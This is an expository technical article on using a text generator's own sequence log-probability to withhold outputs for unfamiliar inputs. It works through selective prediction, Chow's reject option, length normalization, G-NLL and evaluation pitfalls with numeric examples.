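# Using a generator's own log-probability to reject out-of-distribution outputs

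## Background: generators, unfamiliar inputs and the option to abstain

A neural network that translates a sentence, summarizes an article or writes a database query produces its output one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole output. This takes almost no extra computation because the network has already computed each token's probability. A very low probability can be a sign that the input is unlike the training data, and the system may then withhold the output and pass the case to a person or another method.

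This technique combines two lines of research. Work on the reject option, which began with character-reading machines in the 1950s, is about when a classifier should decline to answer. Work on out-of-distribution detection is about how to recognize inputs that come from a different source than the training data.

### From softmax choices to the probability of a sequence

A generator is a neural network that takes an input x and produces an output y one token at a time, as y₁, y₂, …, yₙ. At step t, it takes in x and the tokens before yₜ and computes a real number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, so every token gets a positive probability and the probabilities add up to one. A decoding rule then selects either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities.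 The generator appends the selected token to the output and repeats the step until it selects a marker that ends the output.

As Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, set out for language models, these next-token distributions together fix a distribution over complete responses. The link is the chain rule of probability:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

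Each factor depends on all the earlier tokens, so the formula does not assume that tokens are independent of one another.

Suppose a generator translates "It will rain tomorrow" as "Il pleuvra demain", and gives the three French words and the end marker the probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.95 and 0.8. The probability of the output is their product, 0.342. The probability of "pleuvra" is low although the translation is right, because French also allows "Il va pleuvoir demain" and the two versions share the probability.

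In practice, systems add the logarithms of probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. The logarithms of the four factors sum to −1.07, the logarithm of 0.342. This sum is the sequence log-probability. Larger probabilities have larger logarithms, so outputs keep the same ranking. Adding logarithms also avoids a numerical problem. A text of 400 tokens with probability 0.1 each has probability 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, but its log-probability is about −921. No term in the sum is above zero, so longer outputs tend to score lower.

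The formula gives the probability of the output given the input. It has no term for how common the input is, and a generator can assign high probabilities to its output even when the input is quite unlike its training data.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Suppose a generator learned to translate from the daily bulletins of one national weather service. Tomorrow's bulletin from that service is in-distribution, and anything from another source, such as a foreign service's bulletin, is OOD. Researchers also distinguish near shifts from far ones, though there is no sharp line between them. An avalanche warning for skiers is a near shift because it shares much of the bulletins' vocabulary but has some new terms and phrases, while a cake recipe is a far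 shift.

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) lists several reasons why unfamiliar inputs arise: no training set contains every situation, sensors break, conditions change after the training data is collected, and some people deliberately construct inputs to mislead a classifier.

### Answering or abstaining

Selective prediction combines a predictor with a rule that decides for each input whether to answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" for the case where the predictor is a classifier; for text, the usual name is selective generation. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the system as a pair (f, g), where f is the predictor and g is a selection function. The system outputs f(x)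 if g(x) = 1 and abstains if g(x) = 0. The value of g(x) is 1 when a score is at least a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise.

Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, apply the same formulation to generated text such as image captions, with a score s(x, f(x)) that depends on both the input and the output. The sequence log-probability, s(x, f(x)) = log p(f(x) | x), is one such score. Because it depends on the output, the check comes after generation. A separate filter that uses only the input can save computation by rejecting a case before generation, but as Hendrickx and colleagues point out, it cannot use the predictor's output to detect likely mistakes.

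Ten invented cases, sorted by score, are enough to define the measures researchers use to judge such a system. The threshold is −8.

| Case | Sequence log-probability | Input | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | in-distribution | right | accept |
| B | −2 | in-distribution | right | accept |
| C | −3 | in-distribution | wrong | accept |
| D | −4 | OOD | right | accept |
| E | −5 | in-distribution | right | accept |
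| F | −6 | in-distribution | right | accept |
| G | −7 | OOD | wrong | accept |
| H | −9 | in-distribution | right | reject |
| I | −10 | OOD | wrong | reject |
| J | −12 | OOD | wrong | reject |

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, which is 70% here (seven of ten). Selective risk is the error rate among the answered inputs. Two of the seven accepted outputs (C and G) are wrong, so the selective risk is 29%, compared with 40% for a system that answers everything. A threshold of −6.5 would also reject G, lowering the risk to 17% at 60% coverage. Raising the threshold does not always lower the risk. At −3.5 only A, B and C pass, and the risk rises to 33%, because the system rejects more correct answers while still accepting C, a wrong answer with a high score.

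On real data with a good score, the trade-off between the error rate and the share of inputs answered is smoother. Geifman and El-Yaniv took an image classifier with about 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and set thresholds for different target error rates. The system answered 96% of the test images with a 5% target and 79% with a 1% target.

A false rejection occurs when the system withholds an output it should have passed, and a false acceptance occurs when it passes one it should have withheld. If the aim is to withhold outputs for OOD inputs, H is a false rejection and D and G are false acceptances.

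AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates two groups, without depending on a threshold. Here it is the probability that a random OOD case has a lower score than a random in-distribution case. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1.0 is perfect separation. The four OOD cases and six in-distribution cases in the table form 24 pairs. The OOD case has the lower score in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83.

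FPR95 is the share of OOD cases that the system wrongly accepts at the single threshold where it accepts 95% of in-distribution cases. With only six in-distribution cases, the system has to accept all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold drops to −9. The OOD cases D and G still pass, so FPR95 is 50%.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when OOD inputs are rare. If one input in a hundred is OOD, a detector that accepts every input is right 99% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, chose AUROC for this reason, though they noted that it is also not ideal when the in-distribution and OOD groups differ greatly in size.

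### Chow's reject option

In 1957, C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation worked out a theory of when machines that read magnetic-ink numerals on checks and other business documents should reject a character. Poor printing made some characters ambiguous, and an undetected misreading was usually far more costly than a rejection. Chow assigned a cost to each correct reading, error and rejection, and derived the decision rule with the lowest expected cost.

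Chow's second paper, from 1970, gives the rule in its familiar form: reject when the largest posterior probability, m, is below 1 − t. A posterior probability is the probability of a class given the observed signal, and t is the loss from a rejection, on a scale where a correct answer has a loss of 0 and an error has a loss of 1. Answering with the most probable class has an average loss of 1 − m and rejecting has a loss of t, so the system should answer only if m is at least 1 − t. If the loss from a manual check is a tenth of the loss from an error, the system should reject whenever m is below 0.9.

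Rejection also discards correct answers, and they make up a larger share of what is rejected as the rule gets stricter. In the example, the best class for a pattern right at the limit has probability 0.9, so nine of every ten such patterns rejected would have been read correctly. Errors are much more common among the low-probability patterns that even a lenient rule rejects, so rejecting those prevents more errors per rejection.

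Often nobody can say how much loss a rejection should count for. One can instead set a maximum selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that all these formulations lead to the same kind of strategy: choose the prediction with the lowest expected loss, and reject when that loss exceeds a threshold. The formulations differ only in how the threshold is found.

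Chow's rule assumes that the posterior probabilities are correct, but a trained network only estimates them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates are inaccurate, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes.

### The largest softmax probability as a baseline

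Hendrycks and Gimpel used a simple score, a neural classifier's largest softmax probability for each input, to detect wrong answers and OOD inputs in images, text and speech. They treated a low value as a sign that the answer was wrong or the input was OOD. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.93, and CIFAR-10 images from photographs of unrelated scenes with an AUROC of 0.95.

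The same experiments showed that the probability is misleading at face value. A classifier of handwritten digits gave pure random noise an average top probability of 91%. Real digits tended to score even higher, and the AUROC was 0.90. A threshold can therefore work even when the probabilities are badly wrong, provided they rank inputs roughly correctly. Geifman and El-Yaniv make the same point about selective classification, where the score has to rank inputs but need not be a true probability.

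*Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) compared the baseline with several more elaborate scores on 17 language datasets, using the BERT language model. The alternatives included averaging over many randomly perturbed runs of the network and training a second model to predict errors. None was consistently and considerably better than the baseline across familiar, OOD and adversarial inputs.

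For a classifier, the largest softmax probability is the probability of its whole answer. The nearest equivalent for a generator is p(y | x), but the parallel is imperfect because classes are mutually exclusive and correct sentences are not. "Il pleuvra demain" and "Il va pleuvoir demain" are both correct translations of "It will rain tomorrow", so the model splits probability between them. Sarkar and colleagues raise this difficulty for image captions, where many sentences can fit the same picture. An output may therefore have a low sequence probability because there are many other good answers.

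### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Rejecting unfamiliar inputs and rejecting wrong outputs are different goals. Hendrickx and colleagues use "novelty rejection" for rejecting inputs too dissimilar from the training data, and "ambiguity rejection" for cases where the model has not captured the relation between input and answer, for instance because two classes overlap or the model is too simple. Training data from the unfamiliar region may fix a novelty problem, but more data of the same kind will not separate classes that really overlap.

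Some methods distinguish ambiguous inputs from novel ones. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which tests each possible label separately against past examples and keeps the labels that are not too unusual. In a problem with two labels, keeping both indicates ambiguity and keeping neither indicates novelty. A two-class softmax does not make this distinction, because its probabilities must add up to one and a value near 0.5 may result from either ambiguity or novelty.

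In the table of ten cases, D is an OOD input with a correct output, and C is a familiar input with a wrong one. A system meant to stop unfamiliar inputs should reject D and accept C, while one meant to stop errors should accept D and reject C. The same scores give an AUROC of 0.83 for detecting OOD inputs and 0.79 for detecting wrong outputs. Varshney and colleagues also treat OOD detection and selective prediction as related but distinct tasks. In practice, systems often have to use one score for both.

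A score that detects wrong outputs well can be much worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the largest softmax probability of a network that labels parts of speech, trained on the *Wall Street Journal*. On newspaper text, this score separated right labels from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.96. When used to detect unfamiliar text, it reached 0.80 on tweets and only 0.61 on weblogs, whose style is much closer to newspaper prose. The weblog result is poor if the aim is to reject everything that is not newspaper text, but less worrying if the aim is to avoid wrong labels, since a network may well label most words correctly in text so similar to its training data.

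## Computing the score from the generator's own tokens

A generator produces one probability per token, so a system has to combine these into a single score before it can apply a threshold, whereas a classifier's largest softmax probability is already one number per input. The system can add the log-probabilities, average them or take the lowest, and these three scores can rank the same outputs quite differently.

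### From token probabilities to a score

During decoding, the system records the probability of each token the generator selects, including the end marker, and adds up the natural logarithms.

Suppose the recorded probabilities for one output are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. Their logarithms are −0.010, −0.020 and −0.030, which sum to −0.061, and the joint probability is 0.94. A second output has probabilities 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. Their logarithms are −0.105, −0.916 and −1.204, which sum to −2.23, and the joint probability is 0.11. A threshold of −1 would accept the first output and reject the second.

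Anyone who runs the generator can read the log-probabilities of its output tokens directly. For models behind a commercial interface, access depends on the vendor. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) names OpenAI and DeepSeek as vendors that provide these values.

The sum can penalize long outputs heavily. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 10-token output has a joint probability of 0.60, and a 100-token output has a joint probability of 0.006. *InfoSFT* (2026) reports similar token probabilities for several language models, with averages between 0.905 and 0.936 on their own correct answers to mathematics and programming questions. A correct 100-token answer with an average token probability of 0.93 has a joint probability of at most 0.0007.

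Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* using Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. In Czech–English translation, uncertainty computed from the sum rose with output length, with a slope of 0.47 on normalized scales. Three automatic measures of translation quality hardly changed with length (slopes of about 0.03 in either direction), so the long translations were scored as more uncertain despite being about as good as the short ones.

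### The sum, the mean and the minimum

The mean log-probability, which translation researchers often call Seq-Logprob, divides the sum by the number of tokens. Its exponential is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.95 for both the 10-token and the 100-token output above. This normalized value can rank outputs, but *MARS* (2024) points out that it is not a probability distribution over them. For example, if a generator has four possible two-token outputs and every token has a probability of 0.5, the four joint probabilities of 0.25 add up to 1, but the four geometric means of 0.5 add up to 2.

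The minimum is the probability of the least probable token in the output. Five invented outputs show how each score can mislead:

| Output | Token probabilities | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, accurate summary | 100 tokens at 0.95 | −5.13 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Guess at an unknown name | 4 tokens at 0.30 | −4.82 | −1.20 | 0.30 |
| Medical instruction with a wrong dose | 39 tokens at 0.99, one at 0.01 | −5.00 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
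| Routine short answer | 5 tokens at 0.85 | −0.81 | −0.16 | 0.85 |
| Right answer that opens with "Okay" | 19 tokens at 0.99, one at 0.05 | −3.19 | −0.16 | 0.05 |

The accurate summary has the lowest sum, lower even than the guess, only because the summary is long. The wrong dose has a higher mean than the routine answer because its 39 high-probability tokens offset the improbable one. The minimum gives the wrong dose a low score, but it also places the right answer far below the guess because the answer's first word is improbable.

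*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) examined low-probability tokens in the reasoning that language models write before an answer. Many were interchangeable words such as "Okay", "Alright" and "Just", where the model had several equally good ways to continue. Others, such as "confuse" and "misunderstood", marked real doubt. Confidence best separated right from wrong reasoning when computed from the 10% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. Beyond 15%, high-probability tokens diluted the signal. Such a score is a compromise between the minimum and the mean over all tokens.

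The minimum also depends on length, because a longer output has more chances to contain an improbable token. If each token independently has a 2% chance of having a probability below 0.1, an output of 10 tokens contains at least one such token 18% of the time, and an output of 100 tokens does 87% of the time. A system can also combine scores. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation* (2024) uses both the minimum and the average token probability as inputs to a classifier. That average is the arithmetic mean, which is even less sensitive to an improbable token than the mean log-probability. In the wrong-dose example, the arithmetic mean is 0.97 and the geometric mean is 0.88.

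In *Language Models for Novelty Detection in System Call Traces*, Fournier, Aloise and Costa (2023) trained language models on records of the requests that programs send to an operating system, and used them to detect new behavior such as misconfigurations. They scored sequences by perplexity, which gives the same ranking as mean log-probability per token. They argue that a test on single events finds only isolated anomalies, and that the joint probability ignores differences in length, which matter in records of thousands of events. Their method reached an AUROC above 95% on most kinds of new behavior. The models scored recorded sequences rather than their own outputs, so the result applies only partly to generators.

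Dividing by length can also overcorrect. In the Llama experiments of Vashurin and colleagues, perplexity fell as outputs got longer, so short outputs were scored as too uncertain. They fit a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from the output length, then subtract the predicted score from the actual one. Suppose the line for the negative sum is 0.5 plus 0.05 per token. It predicts 5.5 for the 100-token summary, which is close to the actual value of 5.13, so the summary doesn't stand out. It predicts 0.7 for the four-token guess, whose actual value is 4.82, so the guess stands out most in the table, followed by the wrong dose.

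The prediction–rejection ratio is 0 if rejecting by the score is no better than rejecting at random and 1 if the score ranks outputs perfectly by quality. With COMET as the quality measure, the correction raised this ratio in translation by an average of 0.09 for the sum and 0.05 for perplexity. The sum did not improve on grade-school mathematics problems. Longer solutions to those problems are wrong more often, so part of the length effect is useful there. The version of the method for such tasks keeps that part, and it needs some outputs with quality labels to estimate how much to keep.

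### Decoding, temperature and tokenization

Each of these scores is computed for a particular output, so it depends on how the system decodes. Greedy decoding selects the most probable token at each step, which does not always lead to the most probable output. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding selects A and ends with a joint probability of 0.18, while the best output starting with B has 0.36. Beam search keeps several partial outputs at each step, and keeping two would be enough to find the better output here. Sampling draws tokens at random, so the same input can pass the threshold on one run and fail on another.

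Temperature changes the probabilities. The system divides every logit by a number T before applying the softmax, and a T below 1 raises the probability of the most likely token. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, the first token's probability rises to 0.94 at T = 0.5 and drops to 0.67 at T = 2. Greedy decoding selects the same token in all three cases, but the recorded log-probability differs, so a threshold set at one temperature is wrong for another.

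The generator assigns probabilities to tokens, not words, so the mean log-probability depends on how the text is tokenized. A surname with a probability of 0.2 contributes −1.61 to the sum if it is a single token. If the vocabulary splits it into four tokens and the last three are certain once the first is known, it still contributes −1.61 but counts as four tokens in the mean. Means from generators with different vocabularies are therefore hard to compare.

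How text is split into tokens can also affect the generator's confidence. *Tokenization counts* (2024) compared addition problems with digits grouped from the left (123 456 7) and from the right (1 234 567). The model was more confident on average with grouping from the right. With grouping from the left, one class of problems produced 53 errors in which a token was off by one, and the correct token was always the second most probable. The lower probability did indicate errors here, unlike the low probability of "Okay".

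### The likelihood of the most probable output

*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for using the plain sum, starting from proper scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a predicted distribution once the outcome is known, and it is proper if no prediction has a lower average penalty than the true distribution. The average penalty of a generator's distribution on outputs drawn from it measures how uncertain the generator's output is.

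The result depends on the rule. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for an output y′ is −log p(y′ | x), and the average is the Shannon entropy of the output distribution. Estimating it takes many sampled outputs. Under the zero-one rule, the penalty is 0 if y′ is the most probable output, y*, and 1 otherwise. The average is then

1 − p(y* | x)

which ranks inputs in the same order as −log p(y* | x). One output is enough to compute it, provided the system can find y*. An exhaustive search is impossible with a vocabulary of over a hundred thousand tokens, so Aichberger and colleagues use the greedy output instead and call the score G-NLL, for greedy negative log-likelihood:

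G-NLL = −Σₜ log maxᵥ p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here v runs over the vocabulary. This is the sequence log-probability of the greedy output with its sign reversed.

They also compare how many samples it takes to estimate each quantity. Let P be the total probability of all outputs whose log-probability is within ε of the maximum. With probability 1 − δ, log(1/δ)/P samples are enough to come within ε of the maximum. For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, that is 10 samples. The corresponding bound for entropy grows with the square of the range of log-probabilities. With a range of 20 and ε = 1, it is 738 samples. Both bounds cover bad cases, so fewer samples may be enough.

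The full decomposition has a second term for uncertainty from limited training data, which would require comparing many possible versions of the model. Aichberger and colleagues, like earlier researchers, leave this term out because it is hard to estimate. G-NLL therefore measures how widely one trained generator spreads its probability. The theory does not guarantee that this spread increases when an input lies outside the training data.

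The experiments test whether the score detects wrong answers. They used six language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and three sets of questions: trivia, elementary mathematics and questions that people had typed into Google. The models answered in short phrases or full sentences. The alternative scores were all based on entropy and used ten sampled outputs per question. G-NLL had the highest AUROC in 13 of 18 combinations of model, answer style and grading method. Its AUROC averaged 0.721, compared with 0.707 for the best alternative, a version of semantic entropy. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how the groups vary. Rejecting the 20% of answers rated least certain left an average accuracy of 72.9% with G-NLL and 72.0% with the best alternative.

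Length normalization lowered the AUROC in all 18 combinations. The drop was small for short phrases but large for some full sentences. For example, the full-sentence AUROC with the pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 0.649 to 0.532, which is close to chance. Aichberger and colleagues attribute this to dilution, as in the wrong-dose example above. The decoding rule also mattered on the trivia questions, where the likelihood of a greedy output was a much better signal than that of a randomly sampled one, and beam search added little.

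### When the most probable output is empty

G-NLL approximates the likelihood of the most probable output, but in some generators that output is useless. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used an exact search to find a model's most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Each added token can only lower a translation's total log-probability, so the search can drop a partial translation as soon as its score falls below that of the best complete one. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the end marker.

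| Search method | Missed the most probable output | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 29.3 |
| Beam search with 10 partial outputs | 57.7% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 2.1 |

BLEU measures the overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The usual search methods gave reasonable translations because they failed to find the most probable output. Even with a stronger model, the most probable output was empty for 25.8% of sentences. In the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), quality peaked at a beam width of 10, and wider beams gave translations that were too short.

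The length effect is part of the cause. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) traces it to label smoothing, a training technique that keeps the model from giving the right token a probability near one. It lowers the probability of each token in a correct translation by about 0.05. Suppose the end marker, and therefore the empty output, has a probability of 0.005 at the first step. A 30-token translation at 0.85 per token has a joint probability of 0.0076, which is higher than the empty output's, but at 0.80 per token its joint probability is only 0.0012, which is lower.

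In log terms, the empty output then scores −5.3 and the full translation −6.7, so any threshold on the sum that accepts the translation also accepts the empty output. The mean separates them, at −5.3 against −0.22. A simple length check would also detect the empty output. Normalization does not fix the underlying model, however. On a subset of the sentences, exact search for the best mean score brought lengths back to normal, but its BLEU of 36.4 was still slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search.

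For these translation systems, the quantity in the zero-one argument would often be the probability of an empty output, which the greedy likelihood does not closely approximate. Aichberger and colleagues checked their approximation on synthetic distributions with vocabularies of at most 100 tokens and outputs of four tokens, where greedy decoding nearly always came close to the maximum. For long outputs, the experimental results are a better reason to use G-NLL than the derivation is.

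### How length and grading distort the evidence

Those results depend on how the experimenters decide which answers are right. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that common grading methods are biased by length. One of them, ROUGE-L F1, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer shares with a reference answer and calculates what fraction of each it makes up. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", the shared sequence is one sixth of the answer and all of the reference. The score is the harmonic mean of the two fractions, 0.29, so the answer counts as wrong at the usual cut-off of 0.5.

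The longer answer also tends to have a lower summed log-probability, so the score seems to detect an error when both it and the grader have only responded to length. Random grading mistakes are less harmful. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2025) shows that flipping each label with probability p changes an AUROC of A to A(1 − 2p) + p. With 10% of labels flipped, 0.80 becomes 0.74, and every method moves toward 0.5 while the ranking of methods stays the same. Mistakes that correlate with the score can change the ranking.

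Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores with seven graders, four models and four question sets. Answer length alone, which they included as a baseline, was competitive when the graders compared words or sentence embeddings, but came last when another language model judged the answers. The language-model judges agreed best with human ratings of 450 answers.

Ielanskyi and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the one behind G-NLL, measured how far a favorable choice of grader can improve a method's standing. They counted how often each of 14 scores ranked among the top three on question answering, first with an average over several language-model judges and then with whichever grader suited the score best:

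| Score | Averaged judges | Most favorable grader |
|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 38% | 69% |
| Answer length alone | 31% | 56% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Minimum token log-probability | 13% | 50% |

Even with the averaged judges, G-NLL did only slightly better than answer length. Length-normalized semantic entropy did best, at 56%, compared with 13% without normalization. But Ielanskyi and colleagues also included tasks such as writing code and following constraints on a text, and they conclude that across the whole set, length normalization does harm almost everywhere except in detecting inputs whose words they had shuffled.

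The original G-NLL results hold up reasonably well under this criticism, because 12 of the 18 combinations used a language model as judge. On short answers, the average lead over the best rival was small, at about 0.02 when answers were graded by word overlap and about 0.01 when graded by the judge. The main practical argument for G-NLL is that it matches methods that need more compute while using only a single output.

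In some tasks length is a legitimate signal, because longer reasoning has more places to go wrong. *TokUR* (2025) found that length normalization lowered the AUROC of the log-likelihood on three sets of mathematics problems, where length alone was again a competitive baseline. Length can therefore help a system reject wrong solutions, but a system meant to reject unfamiliar problems may also reject hard, familiar ones if it relies on length.

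In OOD detection, the labels come from the known source of each input, so a grader cannot distort them. Length can still distort the scores if unfamiliar inputs lead to shorter or longer outputs. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) compared scores with and without length normalization, using ensembles, which combine the probabilities of several separately trained networks. For speech recognizers trained on audiobooks, normalization raised the AUROC for detecting recordings of meetings from 0.90 to 0.98. Meeting utterances averaged 7 words and audiobook utterances about 20, so the unnormalized score probably understated the uncertainty on meetings. For English-to-German translators, normalization raised the AUROC for detecting sentences with shuffled tokens from 0.69 to 0.83.

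When the same translators received French sentences, normalization lowered the AUROC from 0.51 to 0.22. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the French inputs usually scored as more familiar than ordinary English ones. The translators tended to copy the French words into the output with high confidence.

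## Why an unfamiliar input may or may not lower the score

The translation models could score French sentences as familiar because the score depends on p(y | x), the probability of the output given the input, and not on p(x), the probability of the input itself. p(y | x) is often lower when p(x) is low, because networks tend to be less certain on unfamiliar inputs, but training does not guarantee this.

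### The probability of the output and the probability of the input

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) distinguishes generative models, which describe the distribution of inputs, P(X), from predictive models, which describe the distribution of an output for a given input, P(Y | X). A translation model generates text, but it is predictive in this sense because it has learned which German sentences go with an English one, not which English sentences are common.

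An unfamiliar input may not lower the score if the module has learned to ignore its input. Suppose engineers train a module on thousands of examples whose correct output is always "0". Training reduces the average of −log p(y | x), which is lowest when the module gives "0" a probability of 1 for every input. The network can approach this by ignoring the input and raising the constant term in the logit for "0". If that logit ends up 12 above the logits of the nine other digits, "0" has a probability of 0.9999. A weather bulletin, a cake recipe and a string of random characters then all score just below zero, so no threshold can separate them.

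Most real modules ignore only part of their input. Suppose a module labels English sentences as questions or statements, and every question in its training data ends in a question mark. The network may learn to use only the question mark. It will then correctly label a Finnish question with near certainty, so the score is high even though the input is unfamiliar.

### Reversion to a constant guess

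The informal argument for the score is that an unfamiliar input gives conflicting evidence. Some of its features point to one output and some to another, so no token gets much support and the distribution flattens. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose a more exact version. As inputs become less like the training data, they argue, a network's predictions tend toward the best guess it could make without seeing the input at all:

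f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

Here L is the training loss, y₁ to y_N are the training labels, and f is a prediction that stays the same for every input. With the usual loss for classifiers, f* is the frequency of each label in the training data. If four classes are equally common, a confidence of 0.99 drops toward 0.25 on unfamiliar inputs. If 97% of the training labels are "no", it drops only toward 0.97. In the limiting case of the module that always answers "0", f* gives that answer a probability of 1, so the confidence has no lower value to drop toward.

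Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets. To measure how far a test set had shifted, they trained another model to tell its inputs from the training inputs. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the original network's predictions were to the constant guess. Only one dataset was text, a set of Amazon reviews, and to strengthen the shift the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar inputs, so this is weak evidence about unfamiliar text in general.

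In their explanation, each layer multiplies the features from the previous layer by a weight matrix and adds a bias, a constant that does not depend on the input. After training, the weights respond mainly to the few directions in which the training features vary. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so the product is smaller, and it shrinks further in later layers. The biases then dominate the output. In the networks they examined, the biases alone gave almost exactly the constant guess.

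Suppose a familiar input gives three classes the logits 6, 0 and 0, and the biases contribute nothing. The top class has a probability of 0.995. If the input's contribution shrinks to a quarter, the logits are 1.5, 0 and 0, and the probability drops to 0.69. If the input contributes nothing, the probability is 0.33.

Some unfamiliar inputs don't shrink the features. Networks that estimated people's ages from photographs reverted to a constant guess when researchers blurred the pictures, but not when they added scattered noise pixels. The noise made the features larger and raised the estimated ages, possibly because the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

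In a generator, each token depends on both the input and the tokens before it. If the input had no influence, the distribution over each token would be p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), which is a model of what the training outputs look like. The first token and most names and numbers would be uncertain, but the end of a familiar phrase would not be.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found similar behavior in a language model, Llama 2 7B. Here the constant guess came from one part of the fine-tuning data, the examples used to adapt the model to a task. It matched the answers to those examples that required knowledge the model did not have. The researchers varied these answers and observed what the model did with unfamiliar test questions:

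| Answers to unfamiliar training questions | Model's tendency on unfamiliar test questions | Log-probability of the top answer at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D equally often | 25% for each letter | −1.39 |
| only B and C, equally often | 50% for B and 50% for C | −0.69 |
| always "I don't know" | "I don't know" | near 0 |

A threshold works best in the first case. In the last case it would accept the output, which is harmless because the output is an abstention.

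Training with rewards can weaken the signal. In another experiment, the model earned 2 points for the right letter and lost 3 for a wrong letter or for abstaining. A random guess among four letters averages −1.75 points, which is better than the −3 for abstaining, so the model learned to guess. But always answering "B" also averages −1.75 if the right letters are evenly distributed. The usual training loss favors a flat distribution when the model cannot know the answer, but this reward does not favor a flat distribution over complete confidence in one letter.

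These test questions had the same form as the fine-tuning questions and differed only in the knowledge they required. The results therefore apply more directly to a question about an obscure person than to a document in an unfamiliar format.

### Inputs that leave the score high

Some networks become more confident as inputs move further from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for classifiers built on the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input, Vx + a.

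If an input x is scaled by a growing factor α, αx eventually stays within one region, where the logits are αVx + a. The gaps between the logits then grow linearly with α, so the largest softmax probability approaches 1. With two logits separated by 0.5α, the larger one has a probability of 0.73 at α = 2 and 0.993 at α = 10. This happens in almost every direction, provided no two rows of V are identical. Raising the softmax temperature only delays it, because the gaps keep growing.

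The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, while the 2023 paper by Kang and colleagues proves its result about ReLU networks only for inputs within a ball of radius one, so the two results are compatible. Confidence rises if an unfamiliar input moves ever further in a direction that affects the network's output, and it falls if the input points in directions that have little effect.

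Text is closer to the bounded case, because a text generator has a finite vocabulary with a fixed vector for each token, and most current generators also rescale their features at every layer. Overconfidence far from the training data is a more direct concern for a module that takes raw measurements, for example if a sensor starts to report millimeters instead of meters.

A classifier can have low confidence far from its training data. Hein and colleagues show this for a radial basis function network, whose logits are sums of functions that peak at the training points and decay with distance. Far from the data, all the logits approach zero, so the classes become equally probable. They also trained ReLU image classifiers to assign equal probability to every class on noise, and this lowered the classifiers' confidence on unrelated photographs too.

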